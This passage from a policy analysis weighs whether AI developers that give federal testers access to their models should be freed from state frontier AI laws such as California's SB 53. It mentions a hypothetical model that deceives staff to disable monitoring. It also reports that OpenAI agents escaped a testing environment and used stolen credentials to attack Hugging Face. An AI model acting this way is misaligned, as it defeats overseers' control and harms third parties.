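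In the summer, the FTC proposed its policy statement, warning that companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state laws risk deceiving consumers (Law360, *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*). The proposal singled out Colorado's law, which the state had by then repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The statement was still a proposal on July 30, when the R Street Institute responded to the FTC's request for comments in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). A final version would have little bearing on SB 53, which requires companies to publish documents and report incidents but not to change a model's answers.

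The funding threat has also moved slowly. It applies to money left over in the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program after states have paid for building networks. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reported that about $20 billion remained on hold at the end of June 2026, when the program's head promised Congress new guidance "this summer". In early September, her agency said it would not issue further guidance right away on uses other than building networks (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026).

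Even if a funding condition is firm, a state might take the money and still dispute the condition. In November 2026, California accepted its broadband money but disputed federal conditions attached to it, because it still wanted to enforce its own rules on net neutrality and on phone companies' duty to serve everyone (Neenan, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*, 2026). That dispute was about telecommunications rules, not AI laws, but California could respond the same way to a condition aimed at SB 53.

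State AI laws have stayed in force. After Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary model sharing, the law firm Lathrop GPM advised clients that these laws would remain enforceable "until courts rule or Congress acts". On November 15, 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). OpenAI's testing agreement with the federal institute, in place for more than two years, did not prevent the suit.

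### A state that accepts federal participation as compliance

A state can give federal testing legal weight without any action by Congress, because it can decide what counts as compliance with its own law. OpenAI asked California to do this on August 11, 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), the company recommended that the state treat a frontier developer as compliant if it signs a "parallel regulatory framework" such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or enters into a "safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency.

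Lehane argued that federal bodies could run tests that "a state simply cannot do", because the tests require sensitive information and national security expertise. He also wrote that the European code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering. That similarity is a reasonable argument for accepting the code, which commits companies to written safety frameworks and to reporting serious incidents, but not for accepting a federal testing agreement, which has no comparable duties. Because Lehane offered the two as alternatives, a company could have chosen the agreement and avoided both the European commitments and the requirements California was considering.

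Under this wording, a company would also have satisfied state law as soon as it signed the agreement, whatever the tests later found and however much access it gave. OpenAI could have qualified almost immediately. Lehane wrote in the same letter that the company had committed to evaluations with the institute and had announced its intention to sign the European code. In a post about the letter the next day, OpenAI (2025) presented the request as a way to harmonize state rules with national and emerging global standards.

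California did not adopt this proposal. SB 53 became law on September 29, seven weeks after the letter, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The text published by the legal research site Counsel Stack includes a clause on federal equivalence, but the clause covers only the reporting of critical safety incidents.

California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's reporting rules. The federal standard must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's and must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to require reports to California. A developer that wants to use the alternative must declare this to the office. The developer then counts as complying with the state's reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard.

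The developer still answers to California, because breaking the designated federal standard violates SB 53. This holds even if the standard is a guidance document that no federal agency can enforce, so California could make voluntary federal guidance binding on any company that opted in. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops meeting the conditions, for example because a new administration weakens it. A developer can return to the state's own reporting rules by revoking its declaration.

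A testing agreement in its present form would not qualify, because it deals mainly with evaluation before release and the clause requires a standard for reporting incidents. The institute could write guidance on incident reporting that California might accept, but a developer that followed it would still have its other duties. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shortly before the bill passed, describes many of them. A large developer must review its safety framework every year and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. It also must not make materially false statements about how it follows its framework.

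OpenAI's attitude to California's rules later changed, at least in public. By August 2026, after cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, it was asking the state for more regulation, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Recognition by one state would free a company only from that state's duties. A developer that wanted the same treatment everywhere would also have to persuade New York, Illinois and any other state that passed a frontier AI law.

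### The routes compared

| Route | Who decides | Is federal testing a condition? | Can relief end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act of Congress that rewards testing | Congress, then the agency it chooses to certify developers | Yes | Yes, on the grounds and by the procedure Congress sets |
| Act of Congress with no testing condition, such as the 2025 moratorium | Congress | No | On an expiry date in the act, or if Congress repeals it |
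| Federal lawsuits under the December 2025 order | The Justice Department picks cases and courts rule on them | No | Yes, if a higher court reverses the ruling |
| Funding conditions under the December 2025 order | Federal agencies set conditions and states choose whether to accept | No | Yes, a state can resume enforcement and risk losing the money |
| State recognition, as OpenAI proposed in August 2025 | The state | Signing a federal agreement would be enough, but so would signing the European code | OpenAI proposed no terms for ending it, though the state could change its law |
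| SB 53's equivalence clause | California's Office of Emergency Services, then each developer that opts in | No, the developer must meet a federal incident-reporting standard | Yes, the office must end it if the standard no longer qualifies, and a developer can opt out |

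## The case for trading model access for relief from state laws

Supporters of the exchange make four main claims. The first, that only the federal government can test models for the most serious dangers, is a reason for federal testing. The next two, that differing state rules handicap American companies against Chinese ones and that no single state should set national security policy, are reasons for preemption whether or not anyone tests a model. Only the fourth, that companies share more when the government rewards and protects them, connects testing with preemption.

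### Federal expertise

To find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon, testers must be able to tell whether its answers are correct. Grading a proposed change to a warhead design, for example, may require classified knowledge. The testers would then need federal security clearances and a computer network approved for classified information. A state agency might therefore be unable to run the test even if it hired excellent physicists.

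Writing for OpenAI in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) argued that states should not carry out "highly technical reviews", because federal experts have more resources, access to classified systems and the capacity to work closely with company staff. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) likewise cites the federal government's "access to intelligence". In a March 2025 column for Bloomberg Government, Oliver Roberts, an adjunct law professor, called states "ill-equipped to regulate a rapidly evolving and complex technology".

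This claim is the least disputed of the four. Anthropic also asked for federal testers with classified access in March 2025, without asking for preemption. But state officials don't test models under any of the three state frontier laws, so federal testing would not replace a state program. California doesn't need weapons expertise to require a company to publish a safety plan.

### Rewards for sharing

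A voluntary program receives only what companies choose to give it. A developer that hands over an unreleased model with its safeguards removed risks leaking trade secrets, and a regulator or plaintiff could use bad test results against the developer. Supporters expect companies to share more if the government reduces those risks and offers a benefit in return. In OpenAI's 2025 proposal, that benefit was relief from state law.

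An Illinois bill applied similar reasoning to lawsuits. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), in February. It would shield a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" its model caused if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer that had produced a similar protocol could also meet the publication conditions by signing a qualifying agreement with a federal agency or by accepting the European Union's safety requirements. SB 315, the frontier law that Illinois enacted in July, lets a federal standard substitute only for the state's incident-reporting rules.

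Five developers have signed federal testing agreements without relief from state law, though relief might persuade them to give earlier or deeper access. The government can also pressure developers. Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that a Commerce Department export control directive made Anthropic take two models offline in June 2026. Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. In the same article, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, argues that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk in a model. If she is right, fear of such measures may already give companies much of the motive to cooperate that supporters want preemption to provide.

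### Competition with China

Roberts warned that a "fragmented patchwork" of state laws could cost the United States its lead over China. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute made the same argument to a congressional hearing. His written statement, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, compared allowing such a patchwork to "shooting ourselves in the foot". *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), an opinion piece in Fortune, concedes that Beijing regulates AI heavily but argues that Chinese companies benefit from "coherent rules that don't change at state lines".

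State laws formally apply to foreign companies too. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so a Chinese developer that served New Yorkers and exceeded the computing threshold would have duties under it. But OpenAI's 2025 point about enforcement holds if the developer has no American assets.

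A federal reporting duty would be just as hard to enforce against that company, although the federal government has other tools, such as trade restrictions. The argument therefore supports making American rules consistent and cheap to comply with, whether the states or the federal government write them. Its strength depends on how much it costs to comply with the state laws and how far those laws differ.

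### One state setting policy for the country

Thierer told the hearing that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation." Roberts made a similar point about California, where OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have their headquarters.

In Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, Kevin Frazier argued that one state's rule could affect people everywhere. He compared frontier models with the pork in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. A farmer can build separate pens for pigs sold in California, but training a second frontier model for one state is "a billion dollar undertaking". A developer would therefore train one model that satisfies the state's rule and release it everywhere.

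Writing for Andreessen Horowitz, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) made a constitutional version of the argument in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*. They wrote that Congress's failure to act does not entitle states to fill the gap with sweeping laws. They thought many state bills, including proposals in California and New York, imposed costs on other states that far outweighed their local benefits.

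Frazier's argument applies best to laws that change the model itself, such as the shutdown requirement in California's vetoed SB 1047. An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have barred developers from deploying high-risk models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. Neither provision became law. The enacted laws let each company write its own safety framework, so no state tells companies how to train a model.

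### Who still defends a voluntary system

By late 2026, OpenAI no longer argued for a purely voluntary system. Lehane wrote in July that developers of the most capable models should meet "clear requirements", including independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, but he still wanted the federal government to lead testing. Congress was also considering binding rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the September draft, which combined preemption with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models.

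The Trump administration still defends voluntary testing. The framework in the president's June 2026 order gives the government up to 30 days of early access to certain models, according to Gao. The order prohibits using it to create a mandatory licensing or approval requirement. The framework covers models with advanced hacking abilities, but the exact threshold is secret, and the administration has left out models whose weights anyone can download. The order does not offer relief from state law in return for access, and the administration has pursued preemption separately.

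In its June 2026 paper, Google proposed a private oversight body called a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO). Industry would fund it, and a federal agency such as the Commerce Department would supervise it. Its board would include independent directors and industry representatives. The FARO could pay market salaries to attract AI experts, and its staff could hold security clearances.

A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model. It would publish a safety framework and could hire an independent auditor to check each year whether the company had followed the framework. The auditor would work from a predefined set of documents, and the company could respond to the findings before the auditor finalized the report. Before releasing a materially new model, the company would attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework and applied suitable testing standards.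 Once the FARO had adopted technical standards, companies "could be required" to let independent auditors examine their models directly. Google also wanted developers to keep giving national security agencies early access to models that advance sensitive capabilities.

It is unclear how voluntary this system would be. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, described it as verifying "independent, voluntary audits" (Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*). Yet Google modeled the FARO on bodies that "write and enforce binding rules on their members". In a July interview on a Lawfare podcast (Frazier and Walker (2026), in *Scaling Laws*), Walker likened it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Most brokerages that deal with the public must join it, so the comparison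 fits a compulsory system better.

Google had asked for preemption in March 2025 but did not ask for it in the paper. It wrote that it had supported state laws requiring safety frameworks and incident reporting, and that the federal government should "ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" on national security. That wording leaves open whether states could keep their own laws. The benefit Google described for companies was that other countries would ideally accept models the FARO had verified.

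Google's plan would give the public less information than Illinois law does. Auditors would submit their reports to the FARO confidentially, while Illinois will require companies to publish redacted versions. *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, published in Tech Policy Press, criticizes Google for not only recommending rules but "helping define what counts as an AI problem".

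### How many state laws concern frontier models

Supporters often illustrate the patchwork by counting bills. Roberts repeated OpenAI's count and warned that companies could face 50 different sets of safety standards and reporting requirements. Thierer later put the number of bills above 1,000, including almost 50 in California and more than 130 in New York.

Most bills never become law. States adopted roughly 100 AI measures in 2025, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures finding cited in the Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI*. At most two of them, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, were frontier laws. Illinois enacted a third frontier law in 2026. Many other measures deal with particular uses of AI, such as deepfakes or hiring.

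The three laws also cover few companies. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI estimated that, as of May 2026, only three of the models it tracked had taken more than 10^26 operations to train, one from OpenAI and two from xAI. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) notes that the number of covered companies and models could rise rapidly by 2030. But a start-up that builds products on someone else's model has no duties under the three laws, so the Fortune article's warning about compliance costs that exceed development budgets does not describe these laws.

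### Whether one compliance program can serve three states

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, New York's governor negotiated amendments that brought the RAISE Act closer to California's SB 53 after concerns about a compliance patchwork. *The new frontier*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls this a "remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect". The governor signed the amendments in March 2026.

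The framework requirements are now so similar that one document could satisfy them. New York's law and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) list the same ten topics in nearly identical words. Under both, a company must review its framework yearly and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Illinois's framework duty starts only in 2028, a year after the law takes effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

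| Requirement | California | New York | Illinois | Can one program cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | From 2028 | Yes, with one document |
| Transparency report for a new model | Yes | Yes | Yes, with machine-readable summaries | Yes, if the company uses Illinois's format |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Normally every three months | Normally every three months | Normally every three months | Yes, with a copy for each state |
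| Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Yes, if the company always meets the 72-hour deadline |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if the company protects covered employees everywhere |
| Company disclosure statement | No | Yes | Yes | No, because the states need separate filings |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 | No, the company needs an audit for Illinois |

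Suppose that on a Monday morning in 2027, a large developer has good reason to believe that a model deceived its staff to disable monitoring and thereby sharply increased catastrophic risk. The company must notify New York and Illinois by Thursday morning, while California allows 15 days. It could send all three states the same facts on Thursday. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws would require it to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. (CSIS gives Illinois's ordinary deadline as 15 days, but the text of SB 315 sets it at 72 hours.)

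The 72-hour deadline does burden companies. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) points out that New York's deadline runs from a "reasonable belief", so a company may have to report before it has finished investigating. It may then need to correct the report.

New York's disclosure statement requires separate work. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did in the previous five years. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes. A large developer without a current statement may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York and can be fined $1,000 a day. New York also charges large developers a share of the cost of running the law.

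Illinois's audit is the biggest additional requirement. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, have no financial interest in the developer, and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit. But since the three states' framework requirements are so similar, the same audit could help the developer check its compliance in California and New York.

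Congress could simplify incident reporting without preempting state laws. New York and Illinois, like California, let a company meet a designated federal reporting standard instead of their own. If all three states accepted the same federal standard, a company could follow one set of deadlines, although New York would still want copies of its reports.

CSIS compared six state bills with European rules, international commitments and an Anthropic proposal, and found that all of them called for a safety framework, risk assessment, risk mitigation and some public disclosure. It also found that the most demanding state proposals had failed and that those closer to existing industry practice had passed. The American Enterprise Institute's October 2026 comparison finds that the three enacted state laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

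These findings weaken the patchwork argument, though separate enforcement remains a burden. Three attorneys general could interpret the same framework differently, and a developer could face penalties in all three states. The findings also partly support the complaint about large states, because California wrote the rules that the other two largely copied. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. If so, three state legislatures have in effect set a national disclosure rule without a vote in Congress.

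### What compliance costs

The best-known cost estimates concern other rules. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (March 2025), Rinehart examined changes to California's consumer privacy rules and a proposed federal rule on AI reporting, and warned that compliance could cost businesses billions of dollars across the economy.

He obtained part of his evidence by asking ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to play compliance officers and estimate the hours needed in the first year and afterward. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, another version of the article, describes this method. The chatbots consistently gave much higher figures than the official sources, which he took as a sign that governments underestimate costs. But their figures were guesses rather than records of what any company had spent, so they cannot show that the official figures were wrong.

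The American Enterprise Institute (2025) used four language models to estimate that AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, would cost each company $2 million to $6 million over a decade. At the top figure, a large frontier developer would pay an average of $600,000 a year, or 0.12 percent of the $500 million in revenue at which the heaviest state duties begin. This comparison is rough because the frontier laws require different work than AB 1018 would.

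Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, put the annual cost of California's privacy and cybersecurity rules at nearly $16,000 for a small business in the state. His example was a coffee shop rather than a company that trains frontier models.

Disclosure can also harm companies in ways beyond the expense of compliance. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that reports under SB 53 could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. New York and Illinois let companies redact such material if they explain the redactions. According to KPMG, California's public records law exempts incident reports and the risk assessments companies send to the state. These provisions reduce the danger, but a company could still reveal too much by mistake.

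### The worry about future laws

Supporters can accept all this and still worry about future state laws. Lehane praised California, New York and Illinois for moving toward "a common baseline", and said that states could create a national standard by passing laws that mirror one another. But he warned that without discipline, extra provisions would produce "policy creep" and a patchwork of rules that diverts money from safety, especially at start-ups.

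This concern has some basis. The Future of Privacy Forum's chart shows that New York's regulators can write new rules under the RAISE Act, while California relies on recommendations to its legislature when it updates definitions. Illinois added mandatory audits less than seven months after New York's governor signed the RAISE Act. According to CSIS, a pending Michigan bill would use thresholds based on spending, with no 10^26 minimum, so it could cover models that the existing laws leave out. Virginia and Connecticut have recently enacted a different approach based on independent verification organizations.

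CSIS also gives a reason to expect less divergence. It found that frontier bills tend to lose their most controversial provisions as they move through legislatures, and suggested that SB 53 had created a "lock-in effect" that made other bills more like it. This pattern has appeared in only a few states, and other legislatures don't have to follow them. A serious AI accident could also quickly change what legislators are willing to pass.

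Congress could address the worry about future laws by temporarily limiting new state rules for every developer. The Great American AI Act, a draft House bill from June 2026, would preempt state laws on AI development for three years while setting federal duties. If only companies that share their models got relief, other developers would face any new state rules, so supporters of the exchange still need to show that the additional access would be worth leaving those developers out.

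## The case against giving up state laws for voluntary tests

Most opponents of the exchange want the federal government to test AI models. They object to giving up state laws in return, because states can enforce their frontier AI laws in court, while companies can ignore recommendations that come out of voluntary testing.

Opponents' public statements mostly respond to two other proposals, the ten-year moratorium that the Senate defeated in 2025 and the Great American AI Act, the House draft that would pair preemption with binding federal duties. Opponents who think the House draft gives the public too little have even more reason to reject OpenAI's March 2025 offer, which included no duties. Their complaints about the number of state laws at risk apply less well to OpenAI's offer, because its specific request covered only rules on frontier model security.

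### The opponents

In June 2026, 203 legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the House draft's preemption clause, according to the Office of State Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the effort with Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican. The policy nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) assembled the letter. A year earlier, the group had organized a similar letter against the moratorium, and 51 legislators signed both, according to StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*.

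The signers include Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and Bill Cunningham of Illinois. Cunningham's SB 3444 would let a developer use a federal agreement to help qualify for protection from lawsuits. A legislator can evidently support a state offering such a trade and still oppose Congress imposing one.

State attorneys general have also organized across party lines. In November 2025, 36 of them asked Congress not to block state AI laws. New York's Letitia James, one of the leaders, said that "every state should be able to enact and enforce its own AI regulations", as Carrier Management (2025) reported. In September 2026, a group of 26 asked Congress to regulate AI development immediately. They wanted Congress to establish expert-led federal oversight of safety testing, prohibit preemption, and let state officials enforce the federal rules, according to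 the Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026). Minnesota's Keith Ellison compared AI with aircraft and aspirin, which government already regulates, in his office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026).

More than 130 organizations signed another letter that June, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress to Reject the Great American Artificial* (2026). They included the unions AFSCME and SEIU, the consumer group Public Citizen, the child-safety group Common Sense Media and the Alliance for Secure AI. In the letter, published in full in Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), the groups praised the House draft's support for federal standards and its transparency rules for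 the largest developers. But they wrote that Congress could pass those provisions on their merits and should not have to "buy them" with a ban on state regulation.

### The shield argument

Set out step by step, the objection to an exchange like OpenAI's is as follows:

1. A company may decline to take part in the federal tests, or leave later.
2. The testers cannot require a company to change, delay or withdraw a model.
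3. Neither the company nor the government has to publish the results.
4. A company that takes part no longer has to obey state laws on frontier model security.
5. The public therefore loses duties that states can enforce and gains no enforceable duty in return.

In OpenAI's March 2025 submission, Lehane (2025) proposed that companies take part on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", so they could decline, but he did not say whether they could leave after joining. Letting companies decline does no harm by itself, because those that stay out must still follow state law, but it lets each company choose the system it finds easier. A developer with a weak safety framework might join to avoid state scrutiny, while one that feared leaks might stay out. The federal government therefore might not get to test the models that most need it.

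The text also gives testers no power over a release. Congress could change this by exempting companies from state law only if they fix any serious problems the testers find. A company could still refuse, but state law would then apply to it again.

OpenAI did not offer public findings either, but a statute could require a short public summary of each test, with dangerous details left out. The 26 attorneys general similarly asked that government investigators publish findings after AI incidents so the rest of the industry could learn from them.

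Granting the same request for preemption would remove more state duties in late 2026 than in March 2025, when no state had a frontier AI law. It would remove at least the California and New York requirements for safety frameworks. How many other duties it would remove depends on how the preemption provision is drafted.

The conclusion follows for the text as OpenAI wrote it, but supporters can accept that and still defend the trade. Their best reply is that a legal duty is valuable only to the extent that it prevents harm. SB 53 lets a company choose its own danger thresholds, so a good test with no legal force could save more lives than a weak rule with a $1 million penalty.

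This reply would be stronger if companies had refused to share their models without preemption. But five developers have already signed testing agreements, so the public would be giving up the duties state laws impose on developers only for whatever extra access preemption secured.

Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, said in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". OpenAI's 2025 offer fails this requirement if protection means legal duties. If protection means actual safety, whether the offer meets the requirement depends on how well the tests work and whether companies act on the results.

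### Congress's record on technology

Opponents also doubt that Congress would fill the gap. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, told Roll Call that state lawmakers had been a "backstop for tech accountability" for two decades while Congress stalled. The 203 legislators made the same point about social media, saying that Silicon Valley had been free to write its own rules and families had suffered as a result. The recent record on frontier AI supports them, since three states enacted laws between September 2025 and July 2026 while Congress enacted none.

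The legislators overstated their case when they wrote that the House draft would override state laws on AI development without a federal framework to replace them. The draft includes audits, incident reporting and penalties for the largest developers. Their criticism fits OpenAI's 2025 offer much better.

Supporters reply that states may act first, but they lack the specialist staff and security clearances to test models for the worst dangers. The state frontier laws don't require officials to run tests, but enforcing them can still take expertise. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to add extra safeguards once a model gives a novice substantial help with making a pathogen, then decides that its new model falls just short of that threshold. To challenge that decision, California would need people who could evaluate the company's biology tests. It could hire consultants or rely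 on a whistleblower, but a finding from the federal institute might be the best evidence available.

That is a good reason for the institute to share results with state enforcers where confidentiality allows, but it does little to justify removing enforcers who could use those results to hold a company to its promises.

Supporters have a more practical reply to the demand that Congress pass the useful provisions separately: the votes may not exist. The Institute for Law & AI describes the House draft as a real compromise, in which Republican Jay Obernolte, a longtime advocate of preemption, accepted consequential federal measures that he might otherwise have opposed. Preemption can therefore help win reluctant legislators' votes for binding duties. This argument is much weaker for a voluntary program, which companies can join, and have joined, without a vote in Congress.

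### Harms that the tests do not cover

The institute focuses on cybersecurity and on biological and chemical weapons. A test of whether a model gives useful help with nerve agents does not measure how it talks to a lonely 13-year-old. Opponents argue that companies should not escape rules on one kind of harm by passing, or merely taking, tests for another.

State laws cover many such harms. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposes federal ban* lists laws on sexually explicit deepfakes, voter deception, spam calls and the use of algorithms to set rents. Most of the 20 states with comprehensive privacy laws also let consumers opt out of high-risk automated decisions. The groups that wrote to Congress in June 2026 also cited chatbots that had held sexual conversations with children and pushed minors toward suicide, and AI systems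 that had produced biased results in hiring and medical care.

The best reply is that a narrow swap need not touch any of these laws. Congress could list the state duties it was displacing and leave the rest alone. The FRONTIER Act, a later House bill, takes this approach. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), it would bar new state obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve protections for minors, laws that apply to businesses generally, and rules for companies that deploy AI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) describes this as matching preemption to the functions the bill takes on.

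This reply largely succeeds. Other harms are a strong argument against the moratorium and against any version of OpenAI's offer that covered all 781 bills the company complained about, but they don't rule out a swap limited to frontier security.

Opponents answer that companies would not respect the limits. The June 2026 groups focused on the House draft, which would let states regulate how companies deploy AI but not how they develop it. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that states would keep their powers over civil rights, labor, privacy and child sexual abuse material. But the groups argued that developers prevent a model from producing such material largely by training it not to, so a company could portray almost any rule about a model's behavior as a rule about development.

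The groups pointed to California's AB 1064, a bill to restrict chatbots that endanger children. The bill was aimed at deployment, but critics complained that companies would have to change how they trained their models. The groups argued that a state attorney general with a small budget might abandon a case rather than spend years fighting over whether a law regulates deployment or training, so preemption could block enforcement even without a court ruling in its favor.

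How far this fear applies to a testing exchange depends on how the preemption is worded. OpenAI's phrase, rules that "focus on frontier model security", is narrower than "development" but still open to argument. If a state required chatbots to withstand users' attempts to extract sexual content involving children, a developer could call that a security rule. A statute that listed each displaced duty would leave less room for such arguments. Some of the groups' other examples fit OpenAI's offer poorly. They listed an Arkansas law requiring that self-driving cars be able to cross railroad tracks safely, which relief from frontier security rules seems unlikely to affect.

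Even for catastrophic risks, testing a model before release covers only part of what can go wrong. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, reported an attack by an unknown party. Within a week, OpenAI admitted that the attack came from its own AI agents, which had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break in. The attorneys general cited this case in their September letter and noted that Anthropic and Meta had since acknowledged dangerous and unlawful actions by their own agents on the open web.

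The failure at OpenAI was in the company's internal containment. Testing what a model can do might warn of such an escape, but it does not check how well the developer has sealed its own test environment. SB 53 comes closer to addressing this because it requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. But neither SB 53, which was already in force in July, nor OpenAI's federal testing agreement prevented the escape.

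California was still able to sue OpenAI under state law in November. If Congress had granted the broad "liability protections" that OpenAI requested in 2025, the company might have been able to block the suit.

### State laws as experiments

The legislators called states "laboratories of democracy", an idea that goes back to a 1932 dissent by Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote that a state could try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. California Attorney General Rob Bonta applied this idea to AI when Congress considered adding preemption to its 2025 defense bill, warning in a letter that preemption would deny all Americans the benefits of "state-led experimentation".

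California's frontier AI law, SB 53, shows how states can develop AI policy. In June 2025, Governor Newsom's working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which recommended more transparency, whistleblower protections, outside evaluations and a system for reporting harmful events. The group wrote that states could pioneer new policies while working to harmonize them. SB 53 followed in September and adopted much of this approach, and Illinois later added compulsory audits.

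The House draft of June 2026 borrows California's definition of catastrophic risk, revenue threshold and deadlines for reporting incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum also lists whistleblower protections and independent verification among the draft's main requirements. If a deal trading preemption for voluntary testing had stopped states from passing frontier AI laws in early 2025, Congress would have had no enacted American law of this kind to copy.

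But the drafters copied California's wording when SB 53 had been in force for only five months, too soon for anyone to know how well it worked. The states had shown that such a law could pass and that developers would keep operating under it, but not that it made catastrophes less likely.

Researchers may never be able to make the usual comparison between states. Developers generally release the same model across the country, so researchers cannot compare accidents under California's rules with accidents in a state that has no rules. Brandeis's condition also fails if a state makes a developer change a model that people everywhere use. In defending state laws, the groups say states deliberately harmonized them to avoid a patchwork, but the more alike the laws are, the less anyone can learn by comparing them.

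Smaller experiments can still show officials whether a 72-hour deadline produces useful incident reports or hasty ones, and whether outside auditors find problems that companies missed. Illinois's first audits are due in 2028. If Congress exempted companies with testing agreements from those audits in 2027, most of the leading American developers could skip them. Bommasani and colleagues recommended policies that generate evidence partly because the science of evaluating AI was immature. By their reasoning, legislators should be slow to give up an audit program that has not yet produced results in exchange for tests they may never be allowed to read about.

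### What opponents would accept

Some opponents would accept preemption on better terms. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, wrote in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE: AI Moratorium Comment* that preemption would be appropriate if the federal framework were "robust and protective" and state attorneys general could enforce it. Colorado nevertheless joined the September 2026 letter demanding that Congress prohibit preemption. The Institute for Law & AI opposed the House draft as written but said that a similar bill, with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers, would be an "excellent first step".

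Others are less willing to bargain. Sacha Haworth, the executive director of the Tech Oversight Project, said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the House draft traded away state protections "for nothing in return". That is unfair to the bill, which requires audits, but it would be reasonable to say that OpenAI's 2025 offer included no legal duties in return. The June 2026 groups wanted federal minimum standards that states could add to, and said Congress should not displace state laws until it could offer far stronger protections in each area.

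In November 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, the Democrat who wrote the House draft with Obernolte, also called for floor preemption. Broadband Breakfast points out that someone would have to decide when a state law was "more protective" than the federal one. A floor would also leave little room for OpenAI's original bargain. The institute could keep testing models, but participating companies would still have to obey any state law stricter than the federal minimum.

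## The case for preemption only in return for binding federal duties

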